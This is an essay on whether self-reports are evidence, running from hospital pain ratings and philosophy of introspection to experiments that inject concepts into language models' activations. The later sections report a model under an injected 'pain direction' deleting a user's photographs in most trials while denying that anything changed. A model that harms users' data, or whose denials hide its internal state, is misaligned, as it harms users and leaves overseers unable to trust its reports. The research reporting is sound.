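Around 2000, new medical standards required staff to ask every patient to rate their pain from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). The rating joined pulse, breathing, blood pressure and temperature as a "fifth vital sign". Nahmias (2002), in *Verbal Reports on the Contents of Consciousness*, asked whether it resembles the other four, and imagined three doctors who would use it differently. An introspectionist trains her patients to observe and describe their pain in detail. A behaviourist records the number as just more behaviour. A cognitive psychologist treats it as fallible information about an inner state and compares it with what she can learn about the body. Nahmias objected to the behaviourist that the rating, like the number on a gauge, matters only if it indicates something.

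Only the cognitive psychologist can estimate a ratio. In an invented example, 60 per cent of patients in severe pain give a rating of 8 or more, and 5 per cent of other patients do, so the ratio is 12. If the hospital then reserves strong painkillers for patients who say 8 or more, some patients with milder pain will raise their ratings. If 20 per cent of patients without severe pain now say 8 or more, the ratio falls to 3. The patients know their own pain as well as before, but their high ratings are weaker evidence that it is severe. Stoical patients also weaken the evidence, by giving low ratings to severe pain.

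In practice, nobody can count the cases in which pain was present the way Lubinski and Thompson could count injections of cocaine. Doctors can only change something that normally causes or relieves pain. Nahmias's wife, for example, marked her pain on a line before and after an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower body during labour. A change in her mark would be some evidence that her rating followed her pain. But a woman who has just had an epidural expects relief, and that expectation alone could change her rating. To rule this out, researchers would have to give some women saline without telling them. Women who received the drug might still be able to tell from a numb leg.

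To compare a patient's pain rating with an observer's, researchers could ask a nurse to rate the pain from the patient's face, pulse and medical record. They could then test which rating better predicted how much painkiller the patient would need. If adding the patient's rating to the nurse's improved the prediction, the patient's rating would contain information that the nurse lacked.

Pain ratings are weakest on calibration. Children learn from adults when to say "it hurts", but they aren't taught how much pain counts as a 7. The worst pain a person can imagine, which marks the top of the scale, may also depend on the pains that person has had. A drop from 8 to 4 in one patient's ratings is therefore more informative than the same difference between two patients. Researchers sometimes use the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which covers emotional and cognitive aspects of pain as well as its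 intensity, but it still relies on patients understanding its words in the same way.

According to Nahmias, hospitals introduced the pain rating more to secure patients' right to relief than to diagnose them. That purpose can justify acting on weak evidence, because leaving severe pain untreated may be worse than overtreating mild pain. His birthing coach taught that "Pain is whatever she says it is." This may be a good rule for people who care for a woman in labour, but if it defined pain, her reports could not be wrong, and they would no longer be evidence of anything beyond themselves.

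### The case against calibration

Some philosophers doubt that researchers can calibrate reports of experience the way they have calibrated instruments. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how investigators developed the thermometer. Early devices could show only that one thing was hotter than another. Investigators then found fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, at which all the devices should agree. They used these to construct a scale between the points and eventually extended it beyond them.

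Experience does not seem to offer fixed points. Suppose a screen shows a triangle for 50 milliseconds. A woman who is asked only whether anything appeared will usually be right, and she may rate her experience as clear. If she is asked whether the shape was a triangle or a square, she will make more mistakes and may rate the same glimpse as unclear. Experiments have found that clarity ratings tend to follow people's confidence, which falls as tasks become harder. Even the point at which people report no experience at all depends on the task and on their motivation.

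Makers of thermometers could also assume that water has exactly one temperature at a time, so if two simultaneous readings differed, at least one was wrong. But a man who pictures a house may be unable to say how many windows it has, and his image may have no definite number. If so, giving two different answers would not show that he had made a mistake about the image.

Investigators could check the reports against other measures, such as brain recordings or people's ability to tell stimuli apart, but these measures give conflicting results about when a person consciously sees something. An investigator who picks one to validate the reports has already answered the question that the reports were supposed to help settle. Sceptics add that investigators usually dismiss a report that conflicts with the chosen measure, so a report that agrees with it adds no evidence.

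This last step does not follow. If a brain recording favours pain by 20 to 1 and the patient's words independently favour it by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 60 to 1. The words add evidence even though a doctor would trust the recording if the two conflicted. The triangle example also assumes that the woman has the same experience in both tasks, but trying to identify a shape might change what she sees.

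The rest of the argument is a serious obstacle to using reports to find the exact boundary between seeing and not seeing. It matters less to a dentist, who can learn something from a patient's report that a tooth hurts more than it did yesterday, just as people learned something from devices that could show only that one thing was hotter than another. But a ratio that investigators find with one task and one form of words may not hold with a different task or wording.

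Kriegel defends a modest position he calls introspective minimalism. It holds that a person who introspects an experience is more likely to have it than a person who does not, and that a person who has an experience is more likely to introspect it than a person who does not. He presents these as separate claims, the first about how reliable introspection is and the second about how powerful it is. But each follows from the other, because both are true exactly when the experience and its introspection occur together more often than they would by chance. For reports, this means that the ratio is above 1.

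Kriegel limits the claim to normal people in normal circumstances and excludes experiences that introspection may destroy, such as a basketball player's absorption in the game. Schwitzgebel is one of the best-known critics of introspection, but in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013) he remarked that he and Kriegel "almost agree". Minimalism is easy to accept because it is such a weak claim. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, for example, would raise a probability of 50 per cent only to about 52 per cent.

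### Fluent reports from language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text written mostly by people. A model therefore learns the word "anxious" from sentences, without a parent who watches it for signs of anxiety. It may produce "I feel a little anxious about this" because people write such things in similar conversations. If it would produce the sentence equally often whatever was happening inside it, the ratio is 1. The same is true of "As an AI, I have no feelings" if its developers trained it to give that answer.

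In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check. This is a form of calibration, and its value depends on whether accuracy on those questions carries over to ones nobody can check.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted it. The first model therefore apparently used something that the examples of its behaviour did not contain.

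By contrast, a 2025 experiment by Siyuan Song and colleagues found no evidence that language models have special access to their own knowledge of language. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and researchers can read this number directly. Song and colleagues also asked models whether sentences were grammatical. If a model had special access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched other models' probabilities, but they did not. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage models had in reporting on themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) nevertheless claims, based on new tests, that the most advanced models have privileged access to their own tendencies to respond, though this ability did not transfer easily from one task or model to another. The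 findings are compatible if models have access to some facts about themselves but not others.

The researchers also disagreed about what counts as introspection. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a causal link between an internal state and an accurate report of it is enough. They considered a model that infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. A high temperature tends to produce odd text, so the model can infer the setting from what it has written. Song and colleagues replied that introspection requires privileged access. The causal criterion corresponds to the first of the four checks. In this example it is not enough by itself, because another reader could infer the temperature from the same text, even though the model's report changes with the temperature.

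### Planted concepts

Researchers can alter a language model's internal state much more precisely than a drug alters a pigeon's. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed these numbers and asked the model what it noticed. He works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and first released the study in 2025. The main experiment went as follows:

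1. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations that followed the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for requests about other words.
2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials he added the pattern for one of 50 words to the activations while the model processed the question and answered.
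4. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before it mentioned the word.

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. That result would be unlikely if the true rate of false claims were above 3 per cent, so the ratio of Opus 4.1's success rate to its false-claim rate is probably at least 0.20 / 0.03, or about 7.

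This experiment does well on the first two checks. Lindsey changed the state himself, and the model claimed to detect something before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. He also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not answer "yes" more often.

In a related experiment on intentions, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to answer that the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on how well the word fitted the conversation.

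Failures were much more common than successes. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes on 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent without one, a ratio of only 2.1. Two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept.

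The successful answers also contained many details that nobody could check. In one, the model compared its state to a light that someone had turned on in a dark room full of tools. Lindsey warned that such details may be invented, and he did not claim that the model had experiences.

Lindsey proposed four conditions for "introspective awareness". The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and the influence must not pass through the model's own written output. The fourth condition is that the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. This goes beyond my four checks, which concern only whether the report is evidence of the state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model in a way that makes it likely to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model will probably write "I am thinking about love". This report could have a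 very high ratio even if the model had registered nothing about its own state. Asking the model whether it has an unexpected thought, yes or no, makes this explanation less likely, but Lindsey acknowledged that he had not directly shown that the model represents its own state.

### What later experiments found

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with two large models, Qwen and Llama, and 821 concepts. Qwen reported detecting a thought on up to 54 per cent of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept on no more than 14 per cent. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models could detect that something unusual had happened but not what it was. They compared this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who know that they made a choice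 and invent a reason for it. Qwen's report that it detects a thought is therefore useful evidence, but its report that the thought is about apples is very poor evidence.

They also found that, for many of the layers where they injected a thought, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had itself. They therefore concentrated on layers where it rarely said this about another model. At one of those layers and one injection strength, it still claimed on 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and on 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often than to any of these others, so a readiness to agree with strange suggestions explained part of the effect but not all of it.

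Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, fixed the text of the first part of a conversation, added the pattern while a smaller Qwen model processed that part, and removed it before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was identical with and without the injection, so an observer could not have detected the injection by reading it. When they only asked the question, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3 per cent with an injection and 0.2 per cent without. When they first supplied a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9 and 0.8 per cent.

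*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of this ability in Google's model Gemma. Before developers trained it to act as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection as with one. After this training, it made some true claims and no false ones. When the researchers suppressed the activity that makes the model refuse requests, true and false claims both became more common.

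| Study | Model and condition | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma before assistant training | 40–42% | 42% | about 1 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% | no finite estimate |
| Macar and colleagues | The same, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen, question alone | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
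| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen, with explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 50 |

The ratio therefore depends on both the model and its situation. The document that helped Qwen reduced a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. With a poetic document, Qwen was *less* likely to say yes after an injection than when there was no injection. Someone who knows only that a model said "yes" cannot tell how strong the answer is as evidence of an injection.

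Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. In the assistant version of Gemma, some components produce "no" by default, and others that respond to a disturbance switch them off. This resembles Armstrong's self-scanning, since one part of the system responds to the condition of another and changes what the system reports. The components that identify the concept are largely different from those that detect the disturbance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise kept the visible text fixed and found components that influence whether a model reports a disturbance and where it locates it.

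Critics doubt that detecting a disturbance amounts to knowing one's own state. Singh and colleagues argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the text they receive, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) repeats the criticism. Lindsey had found some ability to distinguish the two, since his models could copy out a sentence correctly and also name the concept he had injected while they read it. But a model that can do this in one task may still fail in another, much as Qwen confused its own thought with one in another model.

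### A state that models act on but do not report

These experiments mostly used concepts like dust and bread. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a "pain direction". Other researchers had found this pattern of activations by comparing a model's responses to descriptions of pain with its responses to descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added it to Llama and Qwen models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing.

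His controls closely match the four checks. In some trials he added nothing, and in others he added a random pattern that disrupted the model's output just as much. After removing the pattern, he also had the model read its own altered answer, to find out how much the text alone revealed. In another test, a model without the pattern read the altered answers as an outside observer.

The models almost never reported pain. In the most favourable condition among the smaller models, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials with the pattern present and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. The first rate is only 1.3 times the second, and a difference of one trial could easily be chance. The largest model named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials.

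Yet the pattern was present and had effects. A simple classifier distinguished pain from sadness in the models' activations with at least 98 per cent accuracy. When Ferrara gave the largest model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction and in 16 to 29 per cent under sadness. After some extra training, the smaller models named the pattern correctly on every new task.

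This is a reason not to take a model's denial as reassurance. In all 17,640 of its main reports, the largest model in its ordinary form answered that nothing had changed, whether or not there had been an injection. The ratio for "nothing has changed" is therefore 1, so the answer is no evidence that nothing has changed.

Ferrara's training also bears on Perez and Long's proposal, because practice on checkable reports did not produce a general ability to report. When Ferrara trained models to report some states and then tested them on others, the models often reported no state or named a similar one from their training.

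"Pain" may also be the wrong name for this pattern. When he asked a model to complete the words "I feel", the pattern never made it mention physical pain. At the usual strength, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless". The name comes from the descriptions researchers used to find the pattern, which may only partly correspond to pain.

### Information that can reach words

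Ferrara's classifier could find information that the models did not put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to look for the information that models can put into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an activation affects later output on average across many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts form a small, privileged set that the model can both report and use in reasoning, while most of its processing remains outside the set.

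Ferrara's result might therefore arise because the pain direction influences what a model chooses without entering the set from which it can report. Researchers could test this by applying the lens to his models. The lens picks out activations by their effect on words, so it would not be a wholly independent check on reports. But it averages over many contexts, so a prediction based on it about what a model will say on a new occasion could still be wrong.

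The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for speech, memory and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the privileged set with "consciously accessible" brain activity, meaning activity that people can describe, control and reason with. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with Lindsey. Some of the study's later analyses responded to their questions.

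Access in this sense concerns what a system can do with information, and experiments can establish it. No ratio in these experiments measures whether the system also feels anything. To estimate such a ratio for experience, researchers would need to compare a model that has an experience with one that does not, and nobody knows how to identify either. The debunking argument raises a similar difficulty for people, but a person listening to another can at least start from his own aches and from a nervous system much like the speaker's. A language model's words resemble human words because it learned them from human text, so the resemblance does not give the listener a comparable starting point.
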